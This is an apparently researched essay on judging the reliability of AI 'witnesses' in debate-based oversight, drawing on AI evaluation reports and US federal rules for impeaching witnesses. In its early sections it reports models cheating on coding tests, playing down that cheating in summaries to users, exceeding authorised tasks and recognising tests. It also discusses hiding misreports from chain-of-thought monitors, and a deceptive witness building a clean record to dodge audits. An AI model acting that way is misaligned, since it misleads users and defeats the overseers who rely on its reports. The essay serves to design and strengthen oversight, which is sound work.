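The rate also depends on what the scorer counts as a failure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the evaluation used over 100 coding tasks.

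METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task disallows. METR estimates Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is its usual rule, and at over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because discarding those runs removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

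The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. As Transformer notes, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. In a debate, each side could quote METR accurately and still cite only the figure that supports its case.

Forkast reports that Sol often played down its cheating in summaries for users, or left it out, while describing it as cheating in its own reasoning. Those summaries should count against Sol as a witness. Cheating is not in itself a misreport, since a model that cheats and then says so has reported truthfully, and a time horizon measures ability. A useful record would therefore separate whether the model did the task properly from whether it gave an honest account of what it did.

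Scorers can disagree about honesty too. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* measures covert actions, which strategically misrepresent, omit or conceal important information. GPT-5's rate of covert actions on the impossible programming task fell from 57% to 2.1% after Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception. If the software judge treated these as rates of misreporting, it would put GPT-5's reliability at 0.43 under the first definition and 0.98 under the second, on opposite sides of the 0.75 threshold.

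Changes to the tests can have a similar effect. In its original card for Astra, OpenAI reported that Sol failed the broken search test ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI updated several of its tests on 22 September and a week later published rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of almost 50. A judge comparing two witnesses should check that both took the same version of a test and were scored by the same definition of failure. Seeing some of the transcripts would also help, since a judge who disagrees with the scorer's definition could then apply another one.

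### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's behaviour in internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it fell short partly in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done".

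Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. A judge should therefore not assume that a more capable witness reports its work more honestly.

These news reports rely on a Wall Street Journal article and give no misreporting rates or numbers of tests. A challenger could use them to show that OpenAI found a problem, but a judge could not tell from them how much less to trust a related model. This matters because, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI plans to find the cause of the problem and apply further training that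 rewards the correct behaviour.

The decision also shows that released models are a selected group. If a developer tests several candidates and releases the one with the fewest failures, part of that model's good score may be luck, and it will tend to fail more often in use than it did in the tests. Results for the rejected candidates would help a judge allow for this.

### Models that recognise a test

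A model may report more honestly when it realises that it is being tested. Researchers call this realisation "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by looking for signs in the chain of thought. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. In its own tests, Apollo found them in 41.1% of Astra's runs, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

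The problem predates Astra. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognising tests, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

OpenAI tried to allow for this by leaving out every simulated task in which either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Astra is also much better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, such as in alternating capital and small letters, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol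 in reasoning of similar length.

A less revealing chain of thought could also make Astra's record look better by hiding misreports from the monitor. Minor flags fell by 30% between Sol and Astra. The same fall would appear if both models behaved equally badly but the monitor caught 90% of Sol's minor misbehaviour and only 63% of Astra's. OpenAI has not shown that this happened, but it found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Many misreports are subtle, and OpenAI notes that subtle misbehaviour can look like an honest mistake, whereas a monitor can often recognise a highly destructive action without seeing the reasoning.

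The broken search test avoids this problem because it depends only on the final message, and Astra's improvement on it was far larger than the fall in minor flags. Poorer monitoring therefore cannot explain all of Astra's progress, although Astra recognising the test still could, at least in principle.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra's results came out about ten weeks later and showed much less misbehaviour. Transformer also raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to be well behaved to pass. If honest models and skilled deceivers would both pass every test, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it doesn't help distinguish them.

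A judge should not treat a clean record as a bad sign. Sol's many failures are strong evidence against it on those kinds of task, but if the judge distrusted Astra for passing them, no result could count in Astra's favour. The judge needs evidence from situations that the model is unlikely to take for a test. Deployment simulation is one attempt to provide this, and OpenAI says that models do not seem able to tell simulated conversations from real ones. However, when another model had to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated coding runs, it picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were perfect. In the software case, engineers could instead check a random sample of the witness's real reviews, chosen after it has finished them so that it cannot know which ones they will check.

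### Carrying a record over to a new version

Models change so often that a record may be out of date before it is long enough to be useful. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If engineers checked five of a witness's reviews each week, they would have about 43 results in that time. Even if all 43 reviews were correct, the true rate of misreports could be as high as about 7%.

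The argument for carrying the old record over is that successive versions often have a lot in common, as the plan to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model illustrates. Starting afresh would also let a developer get rid of a bad record by releasing a slightly different model under a new name. A judge who ignores the predecessor would need another starting estimate of the new model's reliability, and might have to guess.

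The argument for starting afresh is that misreporting rates can rise or fall a great deal between versions. On the broken search test, the failure rate fell from 77.8% to 1.6% between Sol and Astra. On the impossible programming task, it rose from 7% to 29% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

If we treat every test run as a checked report, these figures show what each policy would do. The judge again starts from Beta(9, 1), a belief that the witness is right 90% of the time, and approves if the estimate is above 0.75. Suppose the predecessor failed in 78 of 100 runs, as Sol roughly did. If the judge counts that record in full, the estimate for the new model falls to 0.28, and it would take more than 200 correct reports in a row to raise it above 0.75. If each old report counts for one-tenth of a new one, the estimate starts at 0.56 and 16 correct reports in a row are enough. A judge who ignores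 the old record trusts the new model immediately. That would be right for Astra, but the judge would have no evidence about Astra to base it on.

Suppose the predecessor failed in 7 of 100 runs and the new model fails in 29 of its first 100, as with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The new model's true reliability is 0.71, which is too low for approval. A judge who counts the old record in full would estimate 0.82 and approve the model. A judge who gives the old record one-tenth weight would estimate 0.74, and one who ignores it would estimate 0.73, so both would refuse.

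Giving the old record a small weight therefore seems better than either extreme, because the record influences the judge at first but new evidence soon outweighs it. One-tenth is only an illustration. A developer could measure the best weight, which might differ between kinds of task.

Testing the new version on the old tasks would be better still. OpenAI did this in its simulations by giving Sol and Astra the same 54,218 tasks. An organisation could keep a private set of past software changes with known flaws and have each new version review them before it acts as a witness. The set must stay out of training data, or a new model might do well because it has seen the answers.

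The organisation should also repeat the test when it changes the witness's instructions, even if the model stays the same. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases, but in 8.0% when it had a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Those were mistaken actions, not misreports, but instructions about reporting could plausibly have a similar effect.

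### Who holds the records

Developers hold most of the evidence about how their models behave in use, because users' conversations are private. They also decide what to publish and how much access outsiders get. Apollo, for example, had three days to test Astra and could read its chain of thought on only two of them.

METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the review was meant to protect confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It also said that tests before release cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's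 internal systems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents and whether its training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

Outside researchers may be able to estimate how often models misbehave in some ways without private logs. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final answers. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking, which was also one of the five models, checked the answers for 19 kinds of problem. OpenAI then compared the results with its estimates from private conversations. A sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a problem that occurs in 0.003% of answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* concludes that public conversations can be informative about how often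 models misbehave in real use. But only someone with the private data can confirm this for a new model, and public chats may be a poor guide to how a model reports on a security review.

An organisation that uses an AI witness has its own logs, which cover the work its judge has to assess. It can, without the developer's permission, check the witness's old reviews against flaws that engineers later found. In court, a party may have a duty to disclose such records to the other side, but in a debate the organisation would have to arrange this itself by giving the challenger and the witness's side the same access. For each report, the log should include the model version, the model's instructions, its stated confidence, and whether engineers checked the report at random or because something went wrong.

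## Court rules on impeachment and their use in AI debate

An organisation that keeps good logs of its AI witness's reports still has to decide who may use the logs in a debate, and for what purpose. American federal courts face a similar decision about human witnesses. The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, let lawyers attack a witness's credibility but restrict how they can prove past dishonesty.

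Courts once refused to hear some untrustworthy people at all. Rule 601 ended this practice in federal courts. The drafters' note, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Introducing and Attacking Evidence from Witnesses*, explains that a criminal conviction or a stake in the case no longer disqualifies a witness. Standards of mental capacity had proved elusive in practice, and the drafters thought that juries were well suited to weigh credibility. Five other rules determine most of what a jury can learn about a witness's past:

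| Rule | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 607 | Any party may attack a witness's credibility, including the party that called the witness | None of its own |
| 608 | Testimony about a witness's reputation for truthfulness, and questions about past conduct | No outside proof of that conduct |
| 609 | Proof of criminal convictions | Tests that vary with the crime, its age and the witness |
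| 613 | Proof that the witness earlier said something different | The witness normally gets a chance to explain first |
| 403 | Exclusion of relevant evidence | Only if its dangers substantially outweigh its value |

Rule 607 replaced an older doctrine that a party vouches for the witnesses it calls. The drafters dropped it because a party can rarely choose who saw an event. An organisation does choose its AI reviewer, but it has a different reason to let anyone raise doubts about the reviewer. The team that ordered a review may be the first to notice that it is wrong.

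Rule 403 favours admission. The dangers it covers include unfair prejudice, confusion, delay and wasted time. In the software case, the three old reviews could prejudice the judge, who might stop examining the code, and could waste time if the debaters spend their turns arguing about old changes. A trial judge has to estimate these dangers by intuition, but an organisation could measure them by running debates with and without the record.

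### The bar on outside proof

Under Rule 608(b), a lawyer with a factual basis for the question may ask a witness about a past lie. If the witness denies it, the lawyer cannot call other witnesses or produce documents to prove the lie.

This restriction is much older than the federal rules. When Ambrose Rookwood stood trial for treason in 1696, he offered to prove that the prosecution's main witness had committed highway robbery and other crimes. The prosecutor argued that such accusations were too easy to invent. The court agreed and allowed evidence only of the witness's general reputation. Other courts soon did the same.

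John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading American treatise on evidence, gave two reasons for the bar. Proving an old misdeed can require a trial within the trial. It can also surprise a witness, who cannot prepare to answer every accusation about their whole life. Both problems are smaller with a conviction, because a court record is quick to produce and hard to dispute.

The obvious weakness of the bar is that a witness who would lose credibility by admitting an old lie may keep the jury from learning the truth by falsely denying it. Some federal courts have let lawyers work around the bar by asking whether others, such as an employer, concluded that the witness had lied.

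Courts allow outside proof that shows a witness's bias or interest in the outcome. For example, a lawyer may prove that someone promised the witness a reward for testifying, or that the witness threatened the defendant. Past false accusations can also qualify if they reveal an unusual motive that still applies, such as a strong desire for attention. Courts treat a motive as better evidence than a general tendency to lie because it gives the witness a reason to lie in this case.

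By the same reasoning, the three misreports are better evidence if the AI witness still has the motive behind them, such as earning credit for finished reviews.

Some courts have also allowed outside proof of what Wigmore called corruption, which included a willingness to give false evidence. In 1833 a South Carolina court let a party prove that a witness had said in church that he would swear to a lie on some occasions. The District of Columbia's highest local court has revived the idea. In *Longus v. United States* (2012), it allowed evidence that a police officer had tampered with witnesses in another case. In *Coates v. United States*, it allowed evidence that an informant had once fabricated a confession. Such evidence can be admitted even if it is disputed whether the earlier statement was false, as long as the evidence makes a past lie more likely and its value justifies the risk of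 confusion.

An AI witness's deliberate misreports are closer to corruption than to ordinary bad character, because the witness made them in formal reports that someone was meant to rely on. Honest errors do not resemble corruption, because they show no willingness to deceive.

The reasons for the bar apply less strongly to an AI witness. Its old reports are logged, and the organisation can prevent surprise by giving both sides the log before the debate. A trial within the trial is still possible if the sides disagree about what counts as a misreport. But asking the witness about its past and accepting the answer would achieve very little. A model without access to its earlier reviews has no basis for saying whether they were false, so its denial would be neither a lie nor useful evidence.

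Copying Rule 608 exactly would also exclude evidence of the witness's successes. The rule bars outside proof of specific truthful acts as well as dishonest ones, and allows evidence of a truthful character only after that character has been attacked. This makes some sense for people, because nobody has counted their true statements. For an AI witness, the judge needs the number of correct reports to tell whether three misreports are many or few.

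### Convictions and the attempt to restrict them

Under Rule 609, the test for admitting a past conviction depends on who the witness is and how old the conviction is. If the witness is not a criminal defendant, the jury normally hears about a serious conviction unless Rule 403 excludes it. The court admits a testifying defendant's conviction only if its value as evidence of untruthfulness outweighs its prejudicial effect. For any witness, if more than ten years have passed since the conviction or release from custody, that value must substantially outweigh the prejudice.

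Courts put no number on "substantially", but suppose it meant at least double and a trial judge could score value and danger in the same units. A conviction with a value of 3 and a danger of 4 would be admissible against an ordinary witness but not against a defendant. If the value were 4 and the danger 3, it would be admissible against both.

Under Rule 609(a)(2), the trial judge does not do this weighing for crimes whose elements include a dishonest act or false statement. The judge must admit a conviction for a small fraud nine years ago, even if it seems almost irrelevant to whether the witness is lying now. An organisation would repeat this mistake if it showed the debate judge every confirmed deception by an AI witness, regardless of the task or model version.

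The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, found that many courts admitted defendants' convictions too readily, including ones that resembled the present charge or were otherwise inflammatory. Higher courts rarely correct these rulings, because a defendant can appeal one only after testifying. The committee therefore proposed that, for crimes not involving dishonesty, a conviction's value as evidence must substantially outweigh its danger of prejudice. In the example above, the conviction with a value of 4 and a danger of 3 would no longer be admissible against a defendant.

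The committee had rejected bolder proposals, including abolishing Rule 609 and excluding every conviction that did not involve falsity. Fourteen of the fifteen public comments strongly supported its narrower change. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, or NACDL (2026), was among the supporters and regarded the amendment as an important step towards fairness. The committee approved the amendment by 7 votes to 2 in May 2026, with the Justice Department in favour.

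The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), which oversees the advisory committees, unanimously recommended the change to the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body. But on 20 October, Bantz (2026) reported in *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* that the conference's senior executive arm had intervened and the Justice Department had withdrawn its support. The older test remained in force, and the proposal's future was uncertain.

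The different tests for defendants and other witnesses suggest using different tests in training and deployment. In deployment, an AI reviewer is usually like an ordinary witness, because the judge is deciding what to do with someone else's code. A test that favours admission is a reasonable starting point. In training, the verdict rewards or penalises the witness itself, which makes it more like a defendant. A stricter test makes sense there, though to keep the training signal accurate rather than to protect the model's rights.

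Courts have variously ended the ten-year period at the indictment, the start of the trial or the day the witness testifies. The committee also proposed always using the start of the trial, partly because that date is hard to manipulate. An organisation could similarly close an AI witness's record when a debate begins, so that neither side can gain by choosing when to add a case.

### Inconsistent statements

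Under Rule 613, a lawyer may show that a witness has said something different before. Since December 2024, the lawyer has normally had to give the witness a chance to explain or deny the earlier statement before introducing outside proof of it. The witness may have an innocent explanation for the apparent contradiction, or may admit the earlier statement, which makes further proof unnecessary.

Suppose the AI witness tells the judge that it tested every part of the software change, but the day before it logged that it had skipped two parts. The judge can use the log as a reason to doubt the witness or as evidence that the two parts are untested. Federal courts have long restricted the second use. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, explains in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A)* (2024) that the earlier statement had to have been made under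 oath at a formal proceeding. Otherwise, the jury could use it only to assess the witness's credibility.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended removing this restriction, and the Supreme Court (2026) adopted the amendment on 8 April. Under the amendment, a jury may treat any inconsistent earlier statement as evidence of the facts, as long as the person who made it testifies and the other side can question them about it. The order sets 1 December 2026 as the effective date, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* explains that such changes take effect unless Congress acts to stop them.

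A judge in an AI debate has little reason to follow the old restriction. The log entry was useful mainly for identifying two parts of the code to check. But neither rule helps the challenger use the three old reviews, because it was engineers who contradicted them, and the witness may have stood by every one.

### Machines as sources of evidence

Rules about oaths and cross-examination assume a human witness. The legal scholar Andrea Roth argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that the output of some machines, like human testimony, depends on the credibility of its source. A machine may express its results unclearly, analyse its data badly or be designed to produce false results. She proposed several ways to expose such faults, including access to the machine before trial, testing in the courtroom and impeachment.

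Federal rulemakers have concentrated on an earlier step, which is whether the jury should see the output at all. Human experts have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules worried that a party could avoid these requirements by presenting an AI system's output directly, or through someone who merely pressed a button. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output. In the current draft, the party offering the output must establish that it:

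- will help the jury or judge decide the case;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but the court could rely on other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters on the original draft thought unbiased validation tests could be enough, while others wanted an expert in every case.

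The rule's scope also drew objections. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the American Association for Justice feared it would make ordinary location data and surveillance footage harder to use. Others thought the cost of technical experts would favour wealthy parties. In January 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules heard testimony in favour of writing standards specifically for machine opinions instead of borrowing the language used for human experts.

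In May, the committee revised the draft but held it back for further study. It held expert panels on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that participants struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the project.

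Even if it never becomes law, the draft is a useful model for deciding when an AI witness may appear in a debate. A complete record on similar tasks can help show that the witness's methods are reliable, but not that it applied them properly to the present code, which the debate is better suited to test. An organisation could therefore require a minimum measured reliability before the witness appears, and then have the challenger concentrate on the code.

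The committee reasoned that AI output differs from a human's out-of-court statement because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true of a face recognition program that only returns a match, but a language model can answer questions, and Barnes and colleagues' debate method relies on questioning copies of the model. However, the answers come from the same source as the original report, so a witness that misunderstands the code may answer consistently and still be wrong.

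### Four possible rules for a debate

An organisation could exclude the record, let the two sides select from it, give the judge all of it, or use it only to decide which reports to audit. None of the court rules or debate protocols described so far contains all four options, and no known experiment has compared them, so the comparison below is an inference from court practice, economic models and the earlier calculations.

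The comparison uses the two AI witnesses from the proposed experiment, one right 95% of the time and the other 65%. Each has reported that 100 software changes are safe, and the debates are inconclusive. Approving an unsafe change still loses three units and refusing a safe one loses one, so the approval threshold stays at 0.75. Without a record, the judge starts from a Beta(8, 2) prior, which gives an expected reliability of 0.80.

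| Debate rule | Existing basis | What is inferred | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the record | Debate protocols that use only the present debate; the bar on outside proof | The effects on an AI witness | 120 |
| Challenger selects, witness replies | Adversarial trials | The effects of word limits and shared logs | 80 to 160 |
| Neutral keeper supplies the complete record | Courts' power to call their own witnesses | The keeper and its duties | 80 |
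| Record triggers an audit | None in the court rules or debate protocols discussed here | The whole rule | 56, if each audit costs 0.2 |

The losses depend on these assumptions. In particular, the record would matter much less if the challenger found most of the flaws.

### Excluding the record

Without the record, the judge approves all 200 changes and loses 120 units on the 40 unsafe ones.

In deployment, excluding evidence of a witness's past unreliability mainly helps by making the challenger argue about the code. It also prevents either side from misleading the judge with selected old cases. But the judge then treats both witnesses alike, even though the organisation may know that one is much less reliable. If the claim is too difficult for the debate to resolve, exclusion also removes some of the little evidence available.

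The case for excluding a model's record of past errors is stronger in training. If the judge does not see the record, the reward depends on the present answer and arguments, so a model that has often been wrong can still earn a reward for a true report. The developers can still use the record to decide what to work on next.

Debaters may still hint at what they cannot prove. A challenger might write that the witness has made "the usual mistake", and the witness might claim that its reviews have always been correct. The organisation would need to ban both kinds of statement and remove them before the judge reads the debate. An AI judge may also recognise the witness's model and remember published reports about it, so the organisation should hide the model's name.

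### A selected record with a reply

If the challenger shows three misreports by each witness and the judge treats them as the whole record, the estimate falls to 8/13, or 0.62, for both witnesses. The judge then refuses all 200 changes, including 160 safe ones, and loses 160 units.

The witness's reply may not improve the decision. If the witness shows seven correct reports, the estimate rises to 15/20, exactly the threshold, and with eight the judge approves. If the judge simply counts the examples on each side, the verdict depends on how many fit into a turn rather than on which witness is reliable. Both witnesses have far more than eight correct reports, so such a judge will approve all 200 changes and lose 120 units.

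A more sophisticated judge could do better if the witness's side can cite totals from the log. The better witness, which was right in 95 of 100 checked reports, would gain by revealing its total, while the worse one, which was right in only 65, would prefer not to. If the judge knows that both have access to their totals and treats silence as a bad sign, the loss is 80 units, the same as with a complete record. This requires an honest log and a judge who understands why one side is silent.

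In deployment, a challenger may also know which past failures are most relevant, and can explain the connection more clearly than a table of counts can show it. This is the best argument for letting the parties choose some of the cases.

Opponents are likely to misuse the record by citing vivid failures that have little to do with the present change, and the witness can respond by filling its turn with easy successes. The organisation could borrow from Rule 608 and require a factual basis for each accusation, enforced by software that accepts only links to confirmed reports in the log. Courts may also control questioning under Rule 611 to avoid wasted time and harassment, and a debate could do something similar by setting a separate, fixed allowance for discussing the record.

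Training makes these problems worse, because if a challenger can win by citing old failures, training does less to teach it to find new flaws. Links to the log would prevent the challenger from inventing past misreports, but it could still learn to exaggerate what real ones mean.

### A complete record from a neutral keeper

A neutral keeper would maintain the log and send the judge the full results before the debate. Rule 614, which lets a federal court call and question its own witnesses, is a partial precedent. The judge in the example would estimate the better witness's reliability at 103/110, or 0.94, and the worse witness's at 73/110, or 0.66. The judge would therefore approve only the better witness's changes and lose 80 units, 65 of them on the worse witness's safe changes.

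This removes the challenger's control over which cases the judge sees. In deployment, it also means neither side has to use its turns to argue about totals. But the judge refuses all of the worse witness's changes, including the safe ones, and may not read the code first. The keeper also needs enough independently checked reports to make the record useful.

A neutral source can have too much influence. In *United States v. Tilghman* (1998), described by Open Casebook, a man accused of lying to obtain disability benefits testified in his own defence. The trial judge questioned him at length in front of the jury. An appeals court ordered a new trial because jurors could have inferred from the questions that the judge disbelieved him. A record keeper who labelled an AI witness "untrustworthy" could have a similar effect on a debate judge. Counts, dates, model versions and links to the original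 reports would help the debate judge assess the witness with less reliance on the keeper's opinion.

The keeper still has to decide what counts as a misreport, and the organisation may pressure it if a poor record would delay a product. With 100 checked reports, the keeper would have to relabel ten of the worse witness's 35 misreports as correct before the judge approved its changes. With only 20 reports, seven of them false, relabelling two would be enough. The record should therefore include a separate count of disputed cases, especially when it is short, so the judge can see whether they would change the decision.

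During training, a record of an AI witness's past unreliability would soon be out of date, and basing rewards on it would penalise true reports along with false ones. Developers should therefore not use it to set the reward for an individual answer, but they can still use it to compare versions of the model or decide when training has gone wrong.

### A record that triggers an audit

Under the last rule, the organisation doesn't show the judge the record but uses it to choose which reports to audit. An audit is a slower and more thorough examination than the judge could do. For the software change, a team of engineers might spend several days testing the code. The judge then hears the audit's results, which are evidence about the present claim.

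Suppose an audit catches 80% of unsafe changes and never rejects a safe one. If the organisation audits all 100 changes passed by the worse witness, it catches 28 of the 35 unsafe ones, and the other seven cause a loss of 21 units. The better witness's five unsafe changes cause a loss of 15. If each audit costs 0.2 units, the total is 56. Auditing a random half of all the changes instead would give a total of 92, because many of the audits would go to the better witness's changes.

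Auditing the worse witness's changes is better than refusing them all if an audit costs less than 0.44 units. Auditing the better witness's changes as well is worthwhile only if an audit costs less than 0.12 units. Between these two figures, the record is useful for deciding whose changes to audit.

The audit also has to catch enough unsafe changes to affect the judge's decision. If it caught only 20% of them, a change by the worse witness that passed the audit would have a 0.70 probability of being safe, and the judge should still refuse it. In this example, the audit must catch more than 38% of unsafe changes before the judge should approve a change by that witness. An audit that good may not exist for some claims.

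A deceptive witness could build a good record on routine changes to avoid an audit of an important one. Random audits of witnesses with good records would make this riskier. If auditors check one in ten of these witnesses' reports and catch 80% of the flaws in the reports they check, a false report has an 8% chance of discovery. To remove the expected benefit of lying, the penalty would have to be more than 11.5 times the gain from getting away with it. Auditing half of all important changes raises the chance of discovery to 40%, and the penalty then needs to be only 1.5 times the gain. The penalty deters only a witness that anticipates it and can change its behaviour, but the audits will catch some flaws even if the witness is not deterred.

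The challenger could abuse the rule by demanding audits to delay the project, which is a good reason to base audits on the log rather than on the challenger's request. The organisation might also treat audits as a formality. It could test its auditors by planting known flaws in some of the code.

Targeted audits distort the witness's raw failure rate. Suppose the organisation audits all ten reviews in a programming language where the witness often fails and finds three misreports. It also audits nine of the other 90 reviews, chosen at random, and finds none. The raw failure rate is 3 in 19, or 16%. But each of the nine represents ten reviews, so the best estimate for the whole set is three misreports in 100. Whoever keeps the log should record each report's chance of being audited so that later users can make this correction.

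In training, an audit can supply a more accurate reward than the judge's verdict. The model's record would affect only which answers developers examine, so a true report would still earn a reward. Developers could also include tasks with known answers, which take little effort to audit. The main danger is that the model learns to recognise the kinds of task that trigger an audit and is honest only on those. Randomly auditing some tasks of every kind, with no sign in the prompt, would make that harder to learn.
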